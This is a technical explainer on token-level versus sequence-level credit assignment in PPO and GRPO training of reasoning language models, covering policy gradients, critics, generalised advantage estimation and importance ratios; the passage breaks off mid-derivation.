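# Token-Level and Sequence-Level Credit Assignment in PPO-Style Training of Language Models for Reasoning

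## How reinforcement learning trains a language model to reason

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making those that score highly more likely. Developers now use it to teach large language models to reason. The model writes out a long solution to a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the final answer, and the result serves as the score, or reward. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the landmark systems that showed how much reasoning ability a model can gain this way.

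A solution may contain thousands of small choices, but checking it yields one score for all of them. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much of that score to attribute to each choice. Most current work on it starts from two algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Both algorithms turn a score for a whole answer into updates on individual words or pieces of words.

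Researchers often classify such methods as "token-level" or "sequence-level". These labels combine at least three decisions: which unit of text receives credit, which unit gets a correction when the training data are out of date, and which unit training ignores once the model has moved too far. A method can use different units for different decisions, as GRPO does.

### Generation as a series of decisions

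A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the generation software samples the next token according to those probabilities. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The full generated text, including the reasoning, is the response $y$.

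Reinforcement learning's standard description of this kind of process is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule that leads from one state to the next, and rewards. For a language model, the state at step $t$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, $(x, y_{<t})$, and the action is the next token $y_t$. The rule simply adds the new token to the end of the text. The model is the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters. The reward comes at the end of the response. In mathematics, it is usually 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026). This is an outcome reward, one score for the whole response. Earlier work on chatbots instead used a score from a second model trained on human preferences, but Lambert points out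 in *Lecture 3* that the algorithms are the same either way.

A second description treats the whole response as one action. The prompt is the only state, and the episode ends once the model produces $y$. A problem with one action per episode is called a contextual bandit, and *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) uses this term when comparing the description with the token-level process. *CPGD* (2025) calls the two descriptions the token-level and the response-level decision process.

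Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, show that the token-level and bandit descriptions are equivalent when there is no discounting, meaning that a reward counts as much at the end of a response as it would at the beginning. Language-model training almost always meets this condition. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the score applies to the complete text, so there is no principled reason to give the early tokens a smaller share of it. However, only the token-level description has a state before every token, which lets one ask how promising the solution looked at that point.

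The two descriptions meet in a piece of arithmetic that the rest of the subject depends on. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what precedes it:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. A logarithm turns the product into a sum. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36, and the logarithms $-0.693$, $-0.223$ and $-0.105$ add up to $-1.02$, the logarithm of 0.36.

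### The policy gradient

Training should raise the expected reward. For one prompt this is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y),$$

a sum over every possible response, each weighted by how likely the model is to produce it. To improve $\theta$ by small steps one needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which the parameters should move for $J$ to rise fastest. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is $\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible responses. Nor can one estimate it directly by sampling, because $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ is not a probability distribution.

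An identity from elementary calculus gets around the difficulty. The derivative of $\log f$ is the derivative of $f$ divided by $f$, so $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Substituting this puts the probability back in front of each term, and the sum becomes an average over responses that the model itself generates:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

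The log-probability of the response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, hence

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

Each term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the direction that makes one token more likely in its context, and the reward scales the step. With a 0/1 reward, the update from a correct response makes all of its tokens more likely, whether they belong to a decisive step or to filler. The derivation treats the response as a single action and rewrites its gradient exactly as a sum over tokens, so an update can be computed token by token without deciding which tokens deserve credit.

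This estimator is the core of REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It has one serious weakness, which is noise. Two samples from the same prompt can differ completely in reward, and the estimate jumps about with them. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, where $b$ may depend on the prompt but not on the response. In expectation the baseline changes nothing, because

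$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Subtracting a baseline helps a great deal in practice. Suppose the model solves a problem nine times in ten and the baseline is 0.9. A correct response then counts for $+0.1$ and a wrong one for $-0.9$, so each routine success changes the model much less than a rare failure does. The difference $R-b$ is the simplest estimate of an advantage, which is how much better a choice turned out, or is expected to turn out, than the average choice in the same situation. The same argument works at every token with a baseline that depends on the text so far, which is the basis for methods that make a separate estimate for each token.

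### Why training reuses responses, and what that costs

The policy gradient is an average over responses sampled from the current model. Training on such responses is called on-policy. Strictly, it requires discarding the responses after each gradient step and generating new ones, because the step changes the model.

Generating new responses for every update takes a lot of computation for reasoning models. Lambert puts their answers at 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens each, and machines that finish early sit idle until the longest answer in the batch is complete. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual compromise, which is to generate a very large batch to keep the hardware busy, then split it into minibatches and update the model on each. Its experiments use four minibatches per batch. The first update is on-policy, but each later one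 uses responses from a model one more update out of date, so the fourth uses responses from a model three updates old. Some teams also go through the whole batch several times. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, gives two to four passes as typical and warns that beyond about six the data are too far out of date. Others generate and train at the same time on separate machines, so the copy of the model that generates responses is always at least one step behind.

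The rollout policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, is the version of the model that generated the responses, and the current policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the version being trained. When the two differ, training is off-policy. A plain average over the stored responses then estimates the expected value under $\pi_{\text{old}}$ instead of $\pi_\theta$, because it weights each response by how often the rollout policy would generate it.

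Importance sampling corrects for this. For any quantity $f$ and two distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}[f(z)]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\Big[\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}f(z)\Big].$$

Something that $p$ produces one and a half times as often as $q$ does should count one and a half times in a sample from $q$. PPO and GRPO apply this idea to one token at a time, with the token ratio

$$r_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

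The ratio $r_t$ takes little computation. The software stores the log-probability of each token when the response is generated, recomputes it under the current policy at each update, and exponentiates the difference. But because every token in a response depends on the earlier ones, the exact correction involves more than $r_t$.

### The PPO objective

One could use this ratio to maximise the average of $r_t(\theta)A_t$, where $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$. This average is a surrogate objective, which means it can be computed and used in place of the true expected reward. Its gradient for one token is $r_t A_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, which equals the earlier policy-gradient term at the first update, when $r_t=1$.

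The trouble begins at later updates. Nothing in $r_tA_t$ stops the optimiser from driving a ratio to 3 or to 10 on the strength of a few samples, and the further the current policy moves, the less the old samples reveal about it. Schulman and colleagues therefore changed the objective so that it stops rewarding movement beyond a set range. In the form that DeepSeekMath uses for language models,

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\big(r_t(\theta)A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t(\theta),1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big].$$

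The expectation runs over prompts from the training set and responses from the rollout policy. The factor $1/|y|$ averages over the tokens of a response. The advantage $A_t$ comes from a critic, a second model trained to predict the expected reward from a partial response. The function $\operatorname{clip}$ limits the ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$; Schulman and colleagues suggest $\varepsilon=0.2$. The minimum takes the lower of the two products, which makes the objective a lower bound on the unclipped one.

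One token shows how this behaves. Suppose the rollout policy gave it probability 0.40. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ the range for the ratio is 0.8 to 1.2, so the current probability can lie anywhere between 0.32 and 0.48 before clipping matters. Take an advantage of $+1$ and then one of $-1$:

| Advantage | Current probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
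| +1 | 0.28 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | raises the probability |
| +1 | 0.44 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | raises the probability |
| +1 | 0.52 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| −1 | 0.28 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 0.44 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | lowers the probability |
| −1 | 0.52 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | lowers the probability |

In the two rows marked "none", the minimum does not depend on $\theta$, so its gradient is zero and the token does not contribute to the update. In both rows, the probability has already moved in the desired direction by more than the range allows. When the probability has moved the wrong way (a good token became less likely, or a bad one more likely), the minimum is the unclipped term, and its full gradient is used.

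Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's ratio further outside the range, but it does not keep the ratio inside. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates on other tokens can still move this token's ratio to 1.4. Zheng and colleagues observe that clipping caps the weight on a token with positive advantage at $1+\varepsilon$ but sets no upper limit for a token with negative advantage. Because the range applies to a ratio, it restricts unlikely tokens most. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper edge at 0.012, while a token that starts at 0.90 can never reach it, because that would require a probability of 1.08.

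The original evidence for clipping comes from small networks trained on simulated robotics tasks. Schulman and colleagues ran each variant on seven tasks with three random seeds, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with a range of 0.2 averaged 0.82 over the 21 runs, compared with 0.76 for a range of 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. The best variant that penalized policy change instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was $-0.39$, worse than a random policy, mostly because of a very low score on one task. The policy networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. These experiments are good evidence that the update needs some limit, but weak evidence that 0.2 is the right range for a language model or that clipping should apply to single tokens.

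### The GRPO objective

PPO's critic is usually about as large as the model it serves, so it adds heavily to the memory and computation that training needs. DeepSeekMath adds a second complaint: the reward normally attaches only to the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO does without the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ from the rollout policy, scores them, and uses the group itself as the standard of comparison:

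$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ receives this same whole-response advantage. In a group of eight responses, two of them correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each token of the two correct responses gets $+1.73$ and each token of the six wrong ones gets $-0.58$. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to this part of the update.

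The objective otherwise keeps PPO's shape:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\Big\}\Big].$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the token ratio for token $t$ of response $i$. The last term, with strength $\beta$, penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model, normally the model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. PPO for language models usually has a similar penalty but subtracts it from the reward at each token, so the penalty affects the advantages. According to Lambert, much recent work on reasoning drops the penalty.

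DeepSeekMath reports that GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder competition problems of MATH. Training used about 144,000 questions and 64 responses per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long, which is short by present standards. The model took only one update after each round of sampling, so the rollout policy and the current policy were identical, every ratio equaled 1, and clipping had no effect. The results therefore support the group-based advantage but provide no evidence about the token ratio, which GRPO took over from PPO.

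The factor $1/|y_i|$ gives every response the same total weight, whatever its length. The policy gradient sums over tokens without this factor, which Lambert traces to common practice in implementations. In a batch with one response of 5 tokens and one of 10, each token of the short response has weight 1/5 and each token of the long one 1/10. Each token of a long wrong answer therefore receives a smaller penalty than each token of a short wrong one. Two later methods weight all tokens equally. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, so each token in this example has weight 1/15 and the longer response has twice the total weight of the shorter one. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed constant, such as the maximum length.

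### Where a unit must be chosen

So neither "token-level" nor "sequence-level" describes GRPO well. Brown and colleagues class it with the methods that treat the completed response as the action, which is true of its advantage, while Zheng and colleagues criticise it for working at the token level, which is true of its ratio. In his textbook, Lambert first writes GRPO with one ratio for the whole response, as a shorthand, and then with a ratio for each token. These are different quantities, and the 2024 definition uses a ratio for each token.

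The table lists each point where a designer must choose a unit, along with the units used in PPO as commonly applied to language models and in GRPO with an outcome reward.

| Where a unit must be chosen | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | one score for the response, placed on its last token, often with a small drift penalty at every token | one score for the response |
| Advantage | a separate value for each token, from a critic | one value for the response, copied to every token |
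| Importance ratio | each token | each token |
| Clipping | each token | each token |
| Averaging of the loss | over all time steps in the batch in the 2017 original; often within each response first in language-model versions | within each response, then across the group |

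## The advantage: what it means to credit one token

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, while PPO gives each token its own. To judge either choice, we first need to know how much credit a single token deserves.

### The true advantage

The value of a partial response, $V(x,y_{<t})$, is the expected reward when the model continues from that point by sampling as usual. With a 0/1 reward, it is the probability that the final answer will be correct. The true advantage of a token is the change it makes to this value:

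$$A_t=V(x,y_{\le t})-V(x,y_{<t}).$$

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Segment Policy Optimization* that the general definition of an advantage reduces to this difference for language models, because the chosen token fully determines the next state and no reward arrives before the end. After the last token, the value is the reward $R$.

We can estimate these values by letting the model finish the same partial response many times and counting the correct answers. In a trigonometry example from *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model correctly wrote that $\sin^2x=0$ in one case, then claimed that $x=0$ was the only solution, and the estimated chance of success fell by 0.992. In another response, a correct counting step raised it by 0.430. Changes this large are rare. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, estimated the advantages of reasoning steps on MATH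 problems and found that most steps barely change the chance of success.

The true advantages of a response add up to a familiar quantity. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}A_t=R-V(x).$$

The right-hand side is the advantage of the whole response, with the value of the prompt as the baseline. The tokens' true advantages add up to this total, whereas a whole-response method gives the full total to every token.

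### Two choices that have to match

Suppose a response consists of two choices, each A or B, and the model receives a reward of 1 only if they match. The old policy picks A or B with equal probability both times. The chance of success is 1/2 before the first choice and still 1/2 after it, whichever letter the model picked. After the second choice, the chance is 1 if the letters match and 0 if they don't.

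| Response | Reward | True advantage, first choice | True advantage, second choice | Whole-response advantage, given to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 0 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| AB | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| BA | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| BB | 1 | 0 | +1/2 | +1/2 |

The true advantages of single tokens can capture a reward that depends on the pair, because the second token's advantage is conditional on the text before it, which includes the first choice. Choosing A second has an advantage of $+1/2$ after A and $-1/2$ after B.

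However, an advantage describes only one policy, including how that policy will behave later. The first choice has zero advantage here only because the policy makes the second choice with equal probabilities. Suppose an update raises the probability of A after A to 0.6 and leaves the choice after B at 0.5. The values after the first choice are now 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, the value at the start is 0.55, and picking A first has an advantage of $+0.05$. The advantage computed before the update is still 0. Out-of-date data can therefore hide dependence between steps, which is an issue for the importance ratio to address.

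### Why equal credit still works on average

In the table, the whole-response advantage gives the first choice $+1/2$ or $-1/2$ when the correct value is 0. But a model that starts with A goes on to match half the time, so the two errors cancel on average. Such errors cancel on average for any response and any outcome reward, provided training is on-policy.

To prove it, take one token and give it the weight $R-b$, where the baseline $b$ does not depend on the response. Fix the prompt and the tokens up to and including $y_t$, and average over everything the model might write next. The reward then averages to $V(x,y_{\le t})$, so the weight averages to

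$$\mathbb{E}\big[R-b\mid x,y_{\le t}\big]=V(x,y_{\le t})-b=A_t+\big(V(x,y_{<t})-b\big).$$

The last bracket does not depend on $y_t$. It acts as a baseline for this token and, like any baseline, adds nothing to the expected gradient. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[A_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big].$$

Adding up the tokens gives the same policy gradient on both sides. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves more generally that the weight on an action can be any unbiased estimate of the expected reward after it, minus any quantity fixed before it.

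GRPO departs from these conditions in three places. Its group mean includes the response's own reward, so the baseline depends on the response. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that this introduces bias, and that RLOO, a similar method, avoids it by averaging only the other responses. The bias is mild because subtracting the full mean of $G$ responses gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage. With eight responses, the expected gradient is 7/8 as long as RLOO's and points in the same direction. Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the direction for any single prompt with 0/1 rewards, but it gives relatively more weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. The factor $1/|y|$ is more serious because it depends on tokens still to come and changes the objective from expected reward to the average of $(R-b)/|y|$.

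### Noise grows with length

Giving every token equal credit is right on average, but the update from a single response can be badly wrong. For example, a response might contain $n$ independent choices between A and B, all at even odds, with a reward of 1 if one particular choice is A and 0 otherwise. If each choice has its own parameter, the log-odds of A, then the derivative of the log-probability with respect to that parameter is $+1/2$ if the model picked A and $-1/2$ if it picked B. With a baseline of 1/2, the whole-response advantage is $+1/2$ when the reward is 1 and $-1/2$ when it is 0.

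For the deciding choice, the two signs always agree. An A gives $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$ and a B gives $(-\tfrac12)(-\tfrac12)=\tfrac14$, so every response pushes the parameter towards A by the same amount. Each of the other $n-1$ parameters gets $+1/4$ or $-1/4$ at random. The useful part of the gradient has length $1/4$ for any $n$, while the random part has a typical length of $\sqrt{n-1}/4$. At $n=1{,}000$, the noise is about 32 times as large as the signal. Averaging over $m$ responses divides the noise by $\sqrt{m}$, so it takes about 1,000 responses to reduce it to the size of the signal. With true advantages, the 999 irrelevant choices would each have an advantage of zero, so one response would be enough.

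*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general bound on gradient variance for models whose tokens share parameters. If the whole response receives one reward between 0 and 1, and the average squared length of each token's log-probability gradient is at most some constant $C$, then the gradient estimate from one response of $H$ tokens has variance at most $CH$. The bound grows linearly because each token's log-probability gradient averages to zero given the earlier text, so the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated. Wei and colleagues also bound the noise scale, which is the variance divided by the squared length of the average gradient (exactly $n-1$ in the example above). This bound also grows linearly, as long as the average gradient does not shrink for longer responses. Actual noise could grow more slowly than these upper limits, but in simulated control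 tasks the researchers measured higher noise scales over longer episodes.

### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

PPO tries to remove this noise with its critic, whose output $\hat V_t$ estimates $V(x,y_{<t})$. Training fits the critic to the rewards that responses received. A perfect fit to one response would not give the value at each position, because every position has the same observed outcome. The critic has to learn from many responses which kinds of partial solution tend to succeed.

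PPO turns these predictions into advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in the 2015 paper for simulated robots. Its building block is the change in predicted value across one token,

$$\delta_t=r_t+\hat V_{t+1}-\hat V_t,$$

where $r_t$ is zero until the last token, which receives $R$, and the prediction after the last token is set to zero. With a perfect critic, $\delta_t$ is the true advantage. GAE adds up this change and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 at each token:

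$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\delta_{t+l},\qquad T=|y|.$$

The original formula also has a discount factor, which is 1 here. Collecting the terms shows what $\lambda$ does:

$$\hat A_t=\underbrace{(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^{l}\,\hat V_{t+1+l}+\lambda^{T-t}R}_{\text{estimate of the value after the token}}-\hat V_t.$$

The estimate of what follows is a weighted average of the critic's later predictions and the actual reward. At $\lambda=0$ it uses only the prediction right after the token. At $\lambda=1$ it uses only the actual reward, so the advantage is $R-\hat V_t$.

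Critic errors matter in one part of this formula and are harmless in the other. The term $\hat V_t$ depends only on earlier text, so an error in it is an error in a baseline, which adds noise but no bias. The later predictions depend on the token under evaluation. If the critic overrates what follows that token, the advantage is too high every time, and more data will not correct it. In the two-choice example, suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.5 at the start but predicts 0.7 after a first choice of A, where the true value is 0.5. The first choice then receives these advantages:

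| $\lambda$ | If the second choice matches | If it does not | Average (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| 1 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

Raising $\lambda$ reduces the bias but increases the noise. At $\lambda=1$, the critic serves only as a baseline, much like GRPO's group average, except that its value can change during the response.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) state in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. This is true at $\lambda=1$ but conflicts with the 2015 analysis when $\lambda<1$, because the 2025 derivation removes $\hat V_t$ but not the later value predictions.

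The best setting has varied between experiments. On the robot tasks, values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually did best. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched from 0.95 to 1 for mathematics and chose 1. Yuan and colleagues, who trained a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), got 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Response length may explain part of the difference, because Kazemnejad and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens, while Yuan and colleagues allowed a context of about 8,000, where noise should matter more.

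### How accurate critics are

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested PPO's critic on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH. They sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step and treated the success rate as the true value. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of that value rose gradually during training, to 65% at most. Sampling error in the success rates explains little of the shortfall, because even near 0.5, where that error is largest, a perfect prediction would miss by more than 0.05 only about one time in nine. The critic also often rated hopeless partial solutions as good, and its errors grew towards the end of the reasoning.

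A further test, closer to what credit assignment needs, measured how often the critic gave its highest prediction to the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same partial solution. For most of training, the critic did hardly better than chance. Estimates from a few sampled continuations of each step did far better, so the task was feasible.

The usual diagnostic, explained variance, did not reveal this. It measures the share of the variation in rewards that the critic's predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But a critic can predict rewards well by learning which problems are easy and which are hard, without learning which step of a solution matters.

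Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in a newer model. At fixed points along each response, they checked whether the critic's prediction and the sampled success rate had moved in the same direction. The two agreed 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint tested and 45.91% at the last, so the critic did no better than chance and did not improve with training. In a separate test with a fixed policy, excluding changes that were small relative to sampling noise raised a standard critic's score only from 50.5% to 51.2%.

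*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) names a related pattern "value flattening". Sampled values jump within a response while the critic's predictions stay nearly level. One suggested cause is the training loss, which compares the prediction at every position with the same final reward. For a single response with average prediction $\bar V$,

$$\frac1T\sum_t(\hat V_t-R)^2=(\bar V-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(\hat V_t-\bar V)^2.$$

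The last term penalises any variation within the response, including correct variation. Given enough data, true values would still minimise the loss. But Guo and colleagues note that each prompt is almost its own environment, and a critic may be trained on only about eight responses to it.

### Repairing the critic

PPO can fail outright when applied unchanged to long reasoning. Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy fell from the start of training and responses became much shorter. They traced the collapse to two common practices.

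One habit in PPO training is to start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which learned to score only complete answers and rates unfinished ones low. The critic's predictions then climb as the response proceeds, so the $\delta_t$ are too high on average. Early tokens receive the largest undeserved advantages because their advantages sum the most $\delta_t$ terms. The remedy is to train the critic on responses from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning begins. The other habit is to use $\lambda=0.95$ for the critic's own training targets. The final reward then reaches a token 100 positions earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$, and the critic learns mostly from its own predictions. The remedy is to set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic and keep 0.95 for the policy. With an 8,000-token context, plain PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO scored 35.8%, and PPO with both changes scored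 41.9%.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, from the same ByteDance group, kept both repairs and let the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l},\qquad \alpha=0.05.$$

A response of 1,000 tokens gets 0.98 and one of 10,000 gets 0.998. VAPO also includes four changes unrelated to the critic: a higher upper clipping limit, equal weight for all tokens, an extra loss that imitates correct responses, and 16 responses per prompt. All results below are for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024.

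| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate $\lambda$ for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
| VAPO without the imitation loss | 54 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| GRPO (DeepSeek's result) | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |

The first rows are strong evidence that critic training caused PPO to fail. The evidence that using a critic is better than not using one is weaker. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO is a difference of three problems, although three VAPO runs all peaked at 60 or 61. VAPO also uses an imitation loss, which DAPO lacks, and its lead falls to 4 points without that loss.

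VAPO relies on its critic more than is apparent from the formula. For a long response, the actual reward has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}=e^{-20}$, or two billionths, in the first token's advantage, so early tokens get almost all their credit from the critic's later predictions. VAPO would be unlikely to score 60 if its critic had no useful information about unfinished solutions.

Other repairs change the critic itself. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes a critic that reasons in writing before it gives a value. TPPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, builds each prediction from a running sum. Their starting point is that, for a 0/1 reward and a fixed policy, Bayes' rule gives

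$$\operatorname{logit}V(x,y_{\le t})-\operatorname{logit}V(x,y_{<t})=\log\frac{\Pr(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},R=1)}{\Pr(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},R=0)},$$

where $\operatorname{logit}V=\log\frac{V}{1-V}$. A token raises the value exactly when it is more common in continuations that succeed than in those that fail. TPPO's critic outputs one number per position, adds the numbers up, and converts the sum into a probability. Average scores on mathematical reasoning rose by 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the fixed-policy test, however, agreement on the direction of change rose only from 50.7% to 52.7%. Either small improvements in token credit are very valuable, or much of the gain has another source.

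### Whether a critic is worth having

Critic-free training is common partly because some developers gave up on critics. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, leave PPO out of their analysis in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. They found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain reliable value models by a general and scalable method, and the measurements of token-level accuracy support them. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) likewise treats critics as proxies for credit unless someone has checked them against real continuations.

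Yet training with critics does work at large scale. *S3AC* (2026) describes it for models of up to 397 billion parameters. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes the instability of earlier attempts to how the policy was updated, and reports that the instability lessens when each update is small and has low variance. In one of its experiments, a frozen critic replaced the answer checker as the only source of reward. The policy matched ordinary PPO on responses of up to 5,120 tokens when the critic's output was rounded to right or wrong. With the raw output as the reward, the policy overtook PPO at first but then lost the gain.

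The two bodies of evidence mostly concern different uses of a critic, as a baseline and as a way to credit single tokens. A critic can credit single tokens poorly and still be a good baseline, because a baseline only has to predict rewards. *EVPO* (2026) finds that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts. This is consistent with the critic's use as a baseline, since a negative value means that it predicts rewards worse than a constant would. But a critic with high explained variance can still credit individual steps inaccurately, as the VinePPO tests showed.

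Wei and colleagues measured the trade-off between noise and bias in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They approximate how well a gradient from $B$ responses lines up with the true one, on a scale where 1 is perfect, as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the noise scale and $c$ is the alignment that would remain with unlimited data. A critic lowers $\nu$, but its bias can also lower $c$. Suppose PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, while GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. With 64 responses, PPO's alignment is 0.50 and GRPO's is 0.25. The two are equal at 1,500 responses, and with 4,096, PPO's is 0.79 and GRPO's is 0.90.

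The experiments followed this pattern. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, PPO generally led at small batches. GRPO matched the PPO version that relied least on its critic at 256 or more responses per update, and beat the version that relied most on it at 1,024 or more. On long terminal tasks with a different model, GRPO needed 2,048 responses per update to match PPO, though each setting was run only once. VAPO used 512 responses per update, few enough that a critic should still help.

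Wei and colleagues conclude that a critic is worth using when the computing budget is small. At larger batches, GRPO reaches similar accuracy with less computation. However, their critics were given information hidden from the policy, which in mathematics included the reference answer and a worked solution. A critic without this information would probably lose its advantage over GRPO sooner.

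## The importance ratio: the exact correction and what the token ratio omits

Equal credit works on average only when training is on-policy, but later updates on the same batch are off-policy. An importance ratio can correct for the change in policy fully or partly, depending on which tokens it covers.

### The exact weight for a response

Importance sampling can be applied to a whole response instead of a single token. It then gives the current policy's expected reward from responses that the rollout policy generated:

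$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,R(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho_{1:T}\,R(x,y)\big],\qquad \rho_{1:T}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}r_t,$$

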